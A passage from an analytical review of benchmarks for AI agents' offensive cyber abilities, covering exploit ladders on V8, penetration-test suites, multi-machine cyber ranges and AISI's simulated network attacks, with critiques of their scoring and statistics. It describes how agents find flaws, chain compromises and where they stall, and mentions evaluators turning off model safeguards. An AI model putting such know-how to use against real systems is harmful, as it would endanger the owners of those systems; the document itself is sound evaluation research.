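The exploit-generation figures need some caution. About 69% of the generated attacks ran without syntax errors, and 26% had the intended effect. The paper defines both as shares of all attempts, so the share that works can't exceed the share that runs. Yet for one model, Qwen-Max, it gives 0.01 for command-line attacks that run and 0.95 for those that work. Either the two figures have different denominators or one is wrong. The revision score is also easier to earn than it may seem, because the repaired attack only has to run, not have the intended effect.

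One scenario shows why it is useful to score each stage separately. The target is a document-sharing web application, and the attacker has to log in as an administrator before they can use the weakness that lets them run their own code. GPT-4o was excellent at gathering weaknesses, with an overlap of 0.97, but it ranked each one by what it could achieve alone and ignored the fact that the login had to come first. A pass-or-fail test of the whole attack would only show a failure, and a developer might respond by giving the agent a better vulnerability database, even though the agent had already found nearly all the weaknesses and had only put them in the wrong order.

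Yang and colleagues also measured how much each stage limits the full attack. They had GPT-4o run all the stages in sequence, three times per scenario, and 31% of the 36 runs reached the end. Supplying the experts' list of weaknesses raised this to 50%. Adding the experts' filtering raised it to 53%, or one more run, and adding their decisions raised it to 67%. The better list of weaknesses gave a larger gain than the experts' decisions, although the paper stresses decision-making as the bottleneck. In the remaining third of the runs, the agent had been told which weakness to attack but still couldn't write a working attack.

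The ranking of scaffolds on full attacks also carries over poorly from one test to another. With GPT-4o, an automated version of PentestGPT succeeded in 31% of PentestEval runs, against 3% for PentestAgent and 6% for VulnBot. In the 2026 comparison by Deng and colleagues, also with GPT-4o, PentestAgent and VulnBot both beat PentestGPT on XBOW's challenges and on the 13 machines.

### An older and a newer PentestGPT

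The models tested in PentestEval are too old to show how well current agents perform. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, September 2026) is a more recent but small study that tested two versions of PentestGPT on three public practice machines. The older version ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on a university's own computers. A person executed its commands but made no decisions. The newer version ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and executed its own commands, while a separate program checked and recorded the evidence.

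The older setup solved the easiest machine, Metasploitable 2, in all five attempts. It failed its only attempt at the machine called Bob, completing seven of 14 subtasks, and both attempts at Tr0ll, completing nine and seven of 14. The newer setup solved each machine in all three of its counted attempts, at an average cost of about $6 for Bob and under $4 for Tr0ll.

Lovelace and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of progress in models, because the model, the scaffold, the degree of autonomy and the memory system all changed at once, and no attempt varied only one of them. They note that all three machines have public walkthroughs, which the models may have seen in training. They counted only attempts that ended because of the agent's own behaviour, leaving out crashes, refusals, and runs that hit a budget limit while the agent was still making progress. That is reasonable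 for studying how agents reason, but it means that "three out of three" isn't the success rate an attacker would get from simply launching the tool.

The study is more useful on why agents get stuck. Lovelace and colleagues gave the agent a notebook of places it had already examined, but this didn't help either version. They added the notebook because forgetting is the usual explanation, and it was the most frequent cause of failure in the original PentestGPT evaluation. On these short attacks, though, the newer version never repeated work it had forgotten, which is the problem the notebook was meant to prevent.

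In the older setup's failed runs, the agent usually had the evidence it needed but did not act on it. In one run on Tr0ll, it found the file that revealed a password, misread which part was the password, and then spent about ten rounds guessing logins. In the other Tr0ll run, it forgot that it had analysed a network recording and analysed it again, but it had got past that before it stalled. The newer setup, running on Claude Opus 5, showed the problem more clearly on a longer machine, Hack The Box's Enigma, because the agent forgot nothing. It used up its allowance in all three attempts without gaining a foothold. It spent nearly all its effort examining and testing the same two services in ever finer detail, and the final records of two attempts contain no exploitation task. These failures fit the weakness in decision-making that Yang and colleagues found in much older models, though six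 failed runs are a small sample.

### Published flaws in real software

The other approach tests an agent on one flaw in a real program instead of a complete machine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) summarises three earlier benchmarks of this kind. CVE-Bench is a suite of web vulnerabilities. The best result the paper cites for it is 13%, but GPT-5.6 Sol now scores 93%. BountyBench has 40 web application flaws eligible for a bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw), and it scores finding, exploiting and repairing each flaw as separate tasks. CyberGym is far larger, with 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, and an agent mainly has to produce an input that reproduces the flaw by crashing the program.

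The paper's descriptions of competing benchmarks are not always reliable. For example, its introduction says that a language model judges success in a fourth benchmark, ExploitGym, but a later passage describes a helper program that releases a flag there. The paper's main criticism of the field doesn't depend on such details. A crash proves that the agent reached and triggered the flaw, but an attacker wants to control the program, and getting from a crash to control is usually the hardest part.

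ExploitBench measures that work on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact format for code on web pages) in Chrome and several other browsers. V8 is among the best-defended programs in common use. Google offers $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for any one of these flaws against the version in use. The agent gets the vulnerable source code, working copies of the program, debugging tools, a short description of the flaw, and the *patch* (the change that fixed it), but no example attack.

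Lee and Brumley divide the job into 16 flags, grouped into five ascending tiers. For three of the models, the table shows how many of the 41 vulnerabilities each model reached each tier on in at least one of three attempts. For the top tier, it counts only the highest flag.

| Tier, from the bottom | What the agent has to show | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Its input reaches the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
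| Triggering | The vulnerable version misbehaves and the fixed one doesn't | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Control inside the engine | It can read or alter protected data within V8's own sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Control outside the sandbox | It can do so elsewhere in the program's memory, or learn where things are | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Code execution | The program runs code that the agent chose | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A grading program checks every claim by experiment. For example, it tests whether an attack can read protected memory by putting a random number there and checking that the attack returns it. It repeats the check for three rounds with new values and a different memory layout, so an attack that relies on a memorised address fails. The scores are therefore much more trustworthy than the model's own report or another model's opinion of it.

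The bottom tier mostly tests reading, since the patch shows where the flaw is. The models differ more at the higher tiers. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview triggered 37, so they might have seemed close if the test had stopped there, as CyberGym's main measure does. But Mythos Preview got its own code to run in 18 cases, while GPT-5.5 never did. A high score on a crash-based benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can take over a program.

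The weaker models did best on WebAssembly flaws in which the engine confuses one kind of data with another, because the relevant code is compact. They struggled with flaws in the component that compiles JavaScript while it runs, where an attacker has to reason about the order and timing of several processing steps. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds, but it cost about $204 per attempt, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

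Lee and Brumley tried two changes to the scaffold. Reminders during the attempt raised the number of vulnerabilities on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the engine from 13 to 22, but lowered the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, partly because technical errors ended more of its attempts. Running GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding tool enabled it to achieve code execution on one vulnerability. Neither change brought any publicly available model close to Mythos Preview.

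### What a score on the ladder means

Governments now use the ladder to compare models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applied it to Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, planned to release its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field. It achieved code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

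Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing an exploit because the benchmark gives credit for lower tiers. The two lowest tiers contain five of the 16 flags, so if the score is simply the share of flags earned, a model that reached and triggered every flaw but did nothing more would score 31%. Kimi K3's successes were probably less uniform than that, but its score still doesn't mean it can exploit a third of the flaws. The figure should always appear next to the count for the top tier.

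The two institutes turned off the closed American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. The practical difference between the models may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest for an attacker with no special access.

OpenAI has since reported a score of 100% for its own model, GPT-6 Astra. If that score holds up, ExploitBench can no longer distinguish between the best models, only months after its release, though it can still distinguish between weaker ones.

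A perfect score would not mean that a model can take over an up-to-date browser. The agent has the patch, so the test covers flaws that are already fixed in updated browsers. The agent also attacks V8 in a stand-alone program, whereas a browser normally runs V8 inside a second sandbox, which an attacker needs another flaw to escape. UK AISI and CAISI write that code execution lets an attacker "hijack a target", which is true of the engine but leaves out the browser's sandbox.

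### Current products with no planted flaw

FrontierCyber, a private suite from Irregular, has no patch to guarantee that a flaw exists. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the agent gets current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective that a grader can verify, such as altering a message on a phone without permission. Nobody has planted a flaw or laid out a route. Depending on the challenge, the agent has to discover an unreported flaw or use a known one in a realistic configuration.

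Success on such a test is very strong evidence of an agent's ability. GPT-6 Astra reached its objective on a widely used database system by exploiting a previously unknown flaw that also existed in the latest release, and Irregular had to report the flaw to the software's maintainers. Because the flaw was unknown, the agent can't have read the solution in its training data.

Failures on FrontierCyber are harder to interpret than failures on a practice machine or a V8 flaw, where someone has shown that a solution, or at least the flaw, exists. An unsolved FrontierCyber challenge may be too hard for the agent, or there may be nothing to find. Without known solutions, Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge will be, and sorts them into easy, medium, hard and elite tiers. The predictions seem rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved a slightly larger share of the hard challenges than of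 the easy ones. The targets also change as vendors fix the flaws that agents find, so two models' scores are comparable only on the same snapshot of the suite. Irregular used the same snapshot to compare these two models.

Irregular also simplifies some targets. In one challenge, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and ran its own code there, but Irregular had switched off the browser's outer sandbox.

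### What a named target takes out of the job

All of these tests tell the agent what to attack, and some tell it much more. ExploitBench gives it the name of the flaw and the code that fixed it. PentestEval gives it a web address and the results of a completed scan. On a practice machine, the agent has to find a way in, but it knows that one exists and that the machine is worth the effort. FrontierCyber names the product but not the flaw. A tester facing a company's network has to decide which of hundreds of systems to spend a day on, and may choose the wrong one.

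Some of this difficulty remains even with a single target. In one PentestEval scenario, most models investigated the general framework underlying a reporting application and overlooked the well-documented flaws in the application itself. In AutoPenBench, the agent identified the right application on all 11 real-CVE tasks when a person guided it, compared with six without that help.

These errors become more common with more targets. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts from their 2026 comparison and sorted them into two groups. In the first, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or wrote a faulty command. In the second, it had everything it needed but planned badly or failed to keep track of the attack. It lost a password it had already found, committed too early to one route, or never stopped exploring. Better tools fixed 68% of the failures on XBOW's short challenges,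 but 79% of the failures on a network of five Windows machines persisted regardless of the tools. Adding tools can therefore raise scores on single web targets considerably while doing little for an agent that has to cross a network.

Single-target tests also end as soon as the agent succeeds. ExploitBench stops an attempt once the agent achieves code execution, because Lee and Brumley reason that a practitioner would by then consider everything else on the ladder secondary. After getting onto its first machine, the CISA red team still had to use what it found there to gain access to other machines. An agent can earn full marks on any of the tests above without doing this.

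Kimi K3 never reached ExploitBench's top rung on V8, but it completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had weak defences and AISI gave the model its first foothold, so the model could succeed without the skill that ExploitBench measures.

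## Open ranges with many machines

AISI and some security firms keep their ranges private, but researchers have published several that others can run. The most systematic of these, RangeBench, changes one feature at a time, which helps show what makes a network hard for an agent.

### How designers build a range

Companies often divide their networks into segments, so that a web server facing the internet can't contact the payroll database directly. In a flat network, every machine can reach every other, so an agent can scan them all at the start. *AgentCyberRange* restricts which machines can reach which, so the agent has to route its traffic through machines it already controls.

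Designers also choose where the agent starts. In an *assumed-breach* range, it starts on a machine inside the network. In other ranges, it gets only the address of an exposed service and has to break in.

Each machine has to provide what the attack on the next one needs. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. A *capability dependency* fails if the attacker can't do enough on the earlier machine, for example if they can only read its files but the next attack requires running commands from it. A *runtime dependency* fails if an attack that worked in isolation stops working from its new starting point, perhaps because a firewall blocks a connection or the compromised machine lacks a tool.

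These failures are common. When Jiang and colleagues joined known vulnerabilities at random, 88.5% of the resulting networks started up correctly, but their validation agent could complete the attack in only 4%. Checking both kinds of dependency in advance raised the completion rate to 60%. A network that runs without errors may still be impossible to attack as intended, so an agent's failure there is weak evidence about its ability unless someone has shown that a route exists.

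Most ranges also contain decoys, which are machines that don't advance an attack. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses fully patched installations of ordinary applications such as WordPress as decoys. An agent can't tell at first glance that they are secure.

Designers usually check an agent's progress by hiding something for it to find on each scored machine. Liu and colleagues generate a new flag for each challenge, so an agent can't pass by making one up. *AgentCyberRange* puts markers in different places for ordinary users and administrators to distinguish partial from full control of a machine. Jiang and colleagues give each vulnerable machine its own hidden objective and count the objectives only if the agent reaches them in order.

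Finally, the range has to return to its original state after each attempt. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) notes that an exploit can crash its target and that password attacks can lock accounts. Either would make the range harder for the next agent, while a leftover tunnel between network segments would make it easier. The software behind *AgentCyberRange* therefore gives each attempt its own copy of the targets and cleans up afterwards.

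### A chain of four machines

Suppose a range consists of a public website, a mail server, a developer's workstation and an archive that holds the flag. The website's settings file contains a login for the archive, but the agent can't reach the archive from the website. It breaks into the mail server and then the workstation, which can reach the archive. By now it has run 150 commands, and the only login that works on the archive is the one from the settings file.

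An agent can get stuck here in several ways. It may never have opened the settings file, which is a failure of discovery. It may have read the file but lost the login when its scaffold shortened the transcript, which is a failure of memory. Or it may still have the login but spend the rest of its budget looking for a flaw in the archive's software, which is a failure of planning. In each case the agent controls three of the four machines, so a score that counts machines would be the same.

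Long chains are also hard because the agent must get past every machine, so its chance of finishing falls with each one added. An agent that gets past each machine 80% of the time completes a chain of four in about 41% of attempts (0.8⁴), even if the last machine is no harder than the first and the agent never forgets anything. A low completion rate alone therefore doesn't show that an agent loses track of what it is doing in long attacks.

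### GOAD, Cochise and Incalmo

Game of Active Directory (GOAD) is a practice network of five Windows servers with three Active Directory domains. Happe and Cito use it to test Cochise, a deliberately small scaffold of 630 lines of code. The agent starts on a Linux machine inside the network and has to take over the domains.

Cochise divides the work between a planner and a series of executors. The planner keeps a written list of tasks and findings for the whole attack. For each task it starts a new executor, which runs the commands, returns a summary and is then discarded along with everything else in its working text. This keeps the model's working text short and reduces the cost of running it. In the example above, the archive login would be kept only if the executor put it in the summary or saved it to Cochise's store of findings.

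Happe and Cito ran Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 five times each. Each model took over at least one domain in every run and all three in three of its five runs. Opus compromised about 38 accounts an hour and Gemini about 16, but Opus cost $0.74 per account and Gemini $0.11. The hourly rates varied a lot between runs. They are also only a rough measure of skill, because an agent that takes over a domain's central server can collect every account stored there at once.

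Happe and Cito conclude that GOAD leaves little room to measure further progress. Its network is flat and full of common weaknesses, like that of a badly maintained small company. Five runs per model are too few to rank the two models, but a simple scaffold often takes over the whole network, which suggests that researchers need harder targets.

Cochise lets the model write any command. Incalmo, an earlier system for attacking networks of many machines, puts a layer of software between the model and its tools, so the model can specify a larger action, such as moving to another machine, and leave the individual commands to the software. According to Happe and Cito, earlier work, including Incalmo, found that such layers improve smaller models' results on networks with several machines. They expect stronger models to need less help. In their own pilot runs, a minimal general-purpose agent with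 no long-term record of the attack made the first break-in on GOAD but got no further, which suggests some help was still useful. That result comes from one model with one scaffold, so it is weak evidence about minimal agents in general.

### PACEbench and CAIBench

PACEbench increases the difficulty in stages. It has 17 tasks with one vulnerable machine, seven that mix vulnerable and non-vulnerable machines, and five in which the agent can reach some machines only through others it has already taken over. A last group adds a defence. The vulnerable machines in the mixed networks follow the same specification as those in the single-machine tasks, so a lower success rate in the mixed networks suggests that the agent has difficulty finding the right target.

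Liu and colleagues allowed 80 steps for single machines and 150 for everything else, and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts found the flag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the seven models they tested, and performance fell sharply on tasks with several machines. They concluded, reasonably for 2025, that the models did not yet pose a general threat. But these models are much weaker than current ones, and an agent may run out of its 150 steps before it finishes a chain of machines.

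The easier single-machine tasks also contribute more to the maximum overall score than chains do, despite their lower weight. Liu and colleagues give single machines a weight of 0.2 and chains 0.3, but in the formula as printed, each weight multiplies the number of tasks solved. Under that formula, single machines provide about 45% of the maximum score and chains about 20%, because there are more than three times as many single-machine tasks as chains.

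*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines range exercises with CTF challenges, knowledge questions, privacy tests, and contests in which agents attack and defend simultaneously. The researchers describe the range exercises as practice in incident response, network defence and decision-making, so this part of the suite is not mainly a test of attack chains. In the clearest result, models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20–40% in the attack-and-defence contests. Matching the scaffold to the model changed results in those contests by a factor of up to 2.6. The researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes the CAI scaffold, so their findings about scaffolds need independent confirmation.

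### AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* has eight networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 belong to an attack chain and 113 are decoys. The agent has 500 steps and two hours per network. It is tested with three levels of information: the address of the entry point alone; the address and a map of the network; or the address, the map and details of the weaknesses, such as CVE identifiers or the location of a leaked login.

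With only the entry address, GPT-5.5 took an average of 31.7% of the targets over three attempts, and it took 43.9% of them in at least one attempt. The published percentages fit a total of 41 targets, so 31.7% corresponds to 13 targets, some of them in networks that the agent never finished. No other model averaged more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, but its score leaves out 12 trials that ended when the model refused to continue. The overall figures cover eight networks, four of which also involve evading defences, so they understate what the agents might do on undefended networks alone.

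Several models benefited little from a map of the network, which shows where machines are but leaves the agent to decide which ones are worth attacking. Details of the weaknesses helped more, and GPT-5.5 reached 46.3% when given these details.

In failed attempts, agents spent many steps on machines with no weakness and often did not search the machines they broke into. One chain begins with a company wiki that contains a login for a code repository, and the code there reveals a flaw in another application. Agents broke into the wiki's server but did not systematically search for logins, so they never reached the repository. PentestGPT's second version failed on the same chain.

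In another network, GPT-5.5 found an administrator's login in a database on the first machine, used it on a machine in the next segment, and went on to a third. It stopped there because it didn't get the login for the last machine. The agent can evidently use information from one machine on another, but it doesn't do so reliably.

A separate set of 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications shows a similar problem on a smaller scale. GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% without hints, and 33% when told which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each had. It found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the start page, but 11% of those six interactions away. The designers attribute most failures to agents staying on the obvious pages and never reaching the vulnerable ones.

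### How RangeFactory produced 1,148 ranges

Experts built the networks in *AgentCyberRange* by hand, which limits their number and makes them hard to compare, since they differ in many ways at once. RangeFactory builds ranges automatically from existing single-vulnerability environments.

Jiang and colleagues built RangeBench in three stages. First, agents attacked each environment and recorded what access they gained, and a separate program verified that access. This produced 239 usable vulnerabilities. Next, software fitted the vulnerabilities into network templates and rejected combinations in which one attack could not lead to the next. It kept 1,840 of 23,789 proposals. Finally, an agent with instructions for each attack tried to complete every remaining range. It succeeded on 1,148, which make up the benchmark.

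The 1,148 ranges contain 287 different attack chains. Each chain appears in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 or 50 machines visible to the agent, while the vulnerable machines stay the same. Every chain has three vulnerable machines in sequence, one in each network segment.

This method guarantees that each range has a solution, but it also affects which ranges are included. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did all the checking, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour, so a chain that was possible but too hard for this model would have been rejected. Jiang and colleagues estimated the effect by giving 150 rejected ranges to Kimi K3, which completed 12 of them. RangeBench therefore probably leans slightly towards chains that a fairly capable model can finish when given instructions.

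Passing the check also doesn't make a network realistic. Ghanem criticized automatically assembled ranges because their clues don't fit together as they would in a real company. RangeFactory checks that each attack can follow the previous one, not whether the clues fit together in this way.

### What information, depth and size did to success

Jiang and colleagues tested four models without the attack instructions. Each model had one attempt per condition, again limited to 300 turns and one hour, and refusals counted as failures. At the lowest level of information, the agent got the entry address and the objective. At the middle level, it also got a map. At the highest level, it also got the names of the services to attack, their CVEs, and any logins the attack required.

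| Share of attempts (%) | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the chain with address and objective only | 15.4 | 10.8 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Completed it with a map as well | 20.1 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| Completed it with services, CVEs and logins as well | 55.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 23.5 |
| Took at least the first machine, full information | 73.8 | 62.8 | 57.8 | 44.3 |
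| Completed the chain, about 7 visible machines, full information | 60.8 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 29.0 |
| Completed the chain, about 50 visible machines, full information | 50.2 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 19.2 |

Information had by far the largest effect on success. Naming the targets and supplying the logins roughly tripled the success rate, while the map added two to five percentage points. Maps also had a weak effect in *AgentCyberRange*.

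In a larger collection of Kimi K3's attempts, knowing the targets helped the model break into the first machine and helped even more after that. With only the address and objective, the model took the first machine in 46% of attempts, and about a third of those attempts went on to complete the chain. With full information, it took the first machine in 74% of attempts, and about three-quarters of those went on to complete the chain.

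The highest level gives the agent several things at once, including the CVE and the login, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An agent that knows the CVE may recall a published attack from its training data, and one that has the login doesn't need to search for it.

How far attempts get along the chain is harder to interpret than Jiang and colleagues suggest. They emphasise that between 24.5% and 47% of the attempts that took the first machine failed to complete the chain, and call this a "sustained-compromise gap". Some loss is inevitable when success requires two more break-ins, so it is more useful to compare the success rate at each machine among the attempts that reached it. Kimi K3 took the first machine in 74% of attempts, and the second and third each in 87% of the attempts that reached them. The other models' average progress also implies higher success rates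 after the first machine. GPT-5.6 Luna's rates, for example, were 44%, about 70% and about 76%.

The first machine was thus the hardest for every model, and each later one caused fewer failures. This doesn't prove that the later machines are easy, because an attempt that gets past the first machine is more likely to involve a chain the model is good at, and refusals may already have removed other attempts. Still, there is no sign in the results that these models became less effective as the attack went on, at least over three machines and with the targets named.

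Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to 50 lowered success by roughly ten points for every model and made attempts take 71–84% longer. The one-hour time limit may explain part of the drop in success. With 50 machines, the median attempt by Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took between 57 and 64 minutes, including some delays that did not count towards the limit. The limit probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5.6 Luna's success fell just as much although its median attempt took only 35 minutes. The effect of adding machines might be larger in a more realistic test, since these agents already knew which machines to attack and could ignore the rest.

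### How far to trust one attempt per condition

A benchmark of 1,148 ranges sounds very precise, but the four versions of a chain are closely related. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat only the 287 chains as independent, and calculate a margin of error with Hoeffding's bound, which makes no assumption about how the results are distributed:

*ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2G) = 0.080*

Here *G* is the number of independent chains, 287, and *α* is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Each success rate therefore has a margin of error of at most 8 percentage points, and the difference between two rates on the same chains has a margin of 16 points. Moving from a map to full information raises the success rate by more than 16 points for all four models, though by only 16.9 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect of network size is within the 16-point margin for every model, as are the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

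This is a worst-case calculation, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. All four models also lost about the same amount in larger networks, which makes a real effect more likely, although they all attacked the same chains. Separately, one failed attempt at a chain can't show whether a model would fail every time or succeed half the time, and repeated attempts would help with that.

RangeBench also covers a narrow set of networks. Its chains never branch, and its machines are Linux containers, so it has no Windows domains like those in GOAD. Jiang and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so their results don't show how hard the chains are for the best agents.

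### Irregular's private scenarios

A fixed chain tests whether an agent can follow one route, while Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests how the agent chooses between routes. The firm describes each scenario as an *attack tree*, a diagram that branches wherever the attacker has a choice and records what each step requires. An evaluation can cover a single task, one path through the tree, or a complete campaign with several possible paths.

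The scenarios include features that open ranges mostly lack. Some have simulated employees who vary in how suspicious they are of unexpected messages, and others require the agent to find a login in a meeting recording. Irregular acknowledges that the simulations remain artificial and that its measure of how errors build up is still crude. The draft gives no model scores, so for now it is useful as a description of what to test but not as evidence of how well agents do.

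To compare scenarios, Irregular developed SOLVE+, which rates difficulty for a person on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10. A score below 4 means that a newcomer to security research could manage the challenge, and a score of 9 or more means that it needs top-level skills. The scenario's designers first rate each step on five capabilities: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, gathering information, avoiding detection and manipulating people. They combine the ratings *c₁* to *cₙ* as follows:

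*step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))*

The hardest capability mostly determines a step's score, because each extra point counts as a large increase in difficulty. For example, a step rated 3.0 for exploits and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2. Subtracting *n* − 1 removes the contribution of capabilities rated zero. Irregular then combines the step scores with the same formula and adds one-fifth of a separate rating for planning and coordination across the whole scenario.

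Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russian foreign intelligence. The hardest step, moving to a second machine, scores only 3.4. The planning rating of 4.2 adds about 0.8, and the complete scenario scores 5.4. By these scores, a newcomer could manage any single step, but the whole operation requires an experienced researcher.

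It makes sense to rate a multi-step task as harder than its individual steps, but how much harder is a matter of judgement. Under the formula, ten steps rated 3.0 combine to about 5.3, and twenty combine to about 5.9, before the planning rating is included. Irregular describes the one-fifth share for planning as its current best estimate. Its ratings also measure difficulty for people, and even on AISI's narrow tasks, the time an expert needs poorly predicted where the best models failed.

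### Why long attempts fail

Several of these studies suggest that agents fail on long attacks more because they plan badly than because they forget. Lovelace and colleagues, for instance, found that a notebook of places already examined did not help their agents. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on a related question. They built small networks of services in which the agent has to find a value, carry out a fixed number of other actions, and then use the value again.

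Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 attempts. In nine of the ten failures, it never found the value, so memory problems don't explain them. It often kept trying to log in to one service instead of looking at the web pages of others. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15 attempts, including five in which it had to perform 20 actions before using the value.

Shao and colleagues then tested the explanation by giving Flash either a hint about which services were websites or an uninformative message of the same length. They used 92 generated versions of the task with eight intermediate actions, and 87 gave a valid comparison. The agent found the value in 95% of attempts with the hint and 66% with the uninformative message. Across both conditions, it completed the task in 205 of the 210 attempts in which it found the value. For this model and task, the main difficulty was finding the value.

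The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash behaved very differently, finding the value in 99% of attempts with the uninformative message but only 79% with the hint. After finding it, the model completed the task in only 90 of 249 attempts. Shao and colleagues did not establish why. The model may have forgotten the value, or the test may have suited it poorly. They tested it under the same rules as the older model, limiting every response to 1,024 tokens and ending an attempt after 12 consecutive errors in the required command format. With the uninformative message, the newer model completed 44% of attempts and the older one 64%, which would be surprising if the test suited both equally well.

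Memory may also matter. Peng and colleagues compared scaffolds on web challenges and concluded that memory management was a key factor in performance. On a challenge that required combining several vulnerabilities, only about 17% of attempts completed the chain. The others stalled because the agent had not found every vulnerability or could not combine the ones it had, so this figure alone does not show in how many of them the agent forgot something. The minimal agent that stalled on GOAD also had no way to keep track of a long attack, although Happe and Cito did not test whether adding one would have been enough.

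These results are compatible, because a scaffold can store much of what the model would otherwise have to remember. Forgetting will be more common without good notes, but with them, most of the remaining failures will be failures to search or to choose well.

The conclusion "planning, not memory" is therefore too strong. The best-supported explanation for many failures is that agents never find what they need, such as the logins in the wiki, the web pages several interactions deep, and the value that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. One could call this bad planning, since an agent that planned well would have searched the wiki, but it is different from having a login and failing to use it.

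The tests also put little strain on memory. Shao and colleagues required at most 20 actions between finding a value and using it. RangeBench's depth and size results come from attempts in which the prompt already contained the required logins, so the agent didn't have to remember them. A better test would start every agent on the same compromised machine late in the chain. Half would have the required login only early in the transcript, and the other half would also see it in their instructions. If both groups did equally well, forgetting the login would not explain their failures. Jiang and colleagues' experiment had no such standard starting point, which they acknowledge is needed to separate the difficulty of later attacks from the difficulty of keeping track of earlier findings.

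## The UK AI Security Institute's ranges with a planted attack path

RangeBench's chains are three machines long, and each attempt lasts at most an hour. AISI's private ranges involve much longer attacks. Most of the published results come from two of them: The Last Ones, a simulated company network, and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. No model had finished either before April 2026. By July, the best models were finishing The Last Ones in most of their attempts.

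### The design of The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. Its designers planned a 32-step attack and built in the vulnerabilities it requires. The estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack is less reliable than some of AISI's figures for narrow tasks, because AISI timed experts on over a third of those tasks.

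The agent starts with access to the network, so it first has to explore it. AISI marks the important points on the route as milestones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart of these milestones that runs from M1, initial reconnaissance, to M9, full network takeover. In between, an attacker generally has to find usable logins, gain more access rights and move from machine to machine.

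Because the designers planted the route and know all 32 steps, AISI can record how far each attempt got and give partial credit. The step count is only a rough measure of progress, because the steps may not be equally hard. An agent at step 16 may have done much more or much less than half of the work.

### Why each attempt gets 100 million tokens

AISI lets an agent use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the 2.5 million it allows when it estimates time horizons. Part of the reason is an experiment it ran with Irregular and reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed, while older models gained less from the extra tokens. The experiment used narrow tasks, not ranges, but a small budget should understate an agent's ability even more on a range, where the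 agent has far more to do.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have seen no completions and might have concluded that no model could complete the whole attack. AISI's explanation is that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

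This matters for comparisons with older models, which AISI tested less thoroughly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ten attempts each, but only up to 10 million tokens, and no model has finished within that budget. A larger budget would probably not have let GPT-4o finish, because its progress levelled off early. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had 15 attempts each up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. Beyond 10 million tokens, their curves on AISI's chart are therefore based on half as many attempts as the curves for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

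### Results from April to July 2026

The table lists the results in the order AISI and its partners reported them. One row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which summarises tests AISI ran before the model's release. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Reported | Model | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
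| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | No | AISI |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 | No | AISI |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| May | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | No | AISI |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7 of 10 | – | OpenAI |
| July | GLM-5.2 | 11 | – | – | AISI |
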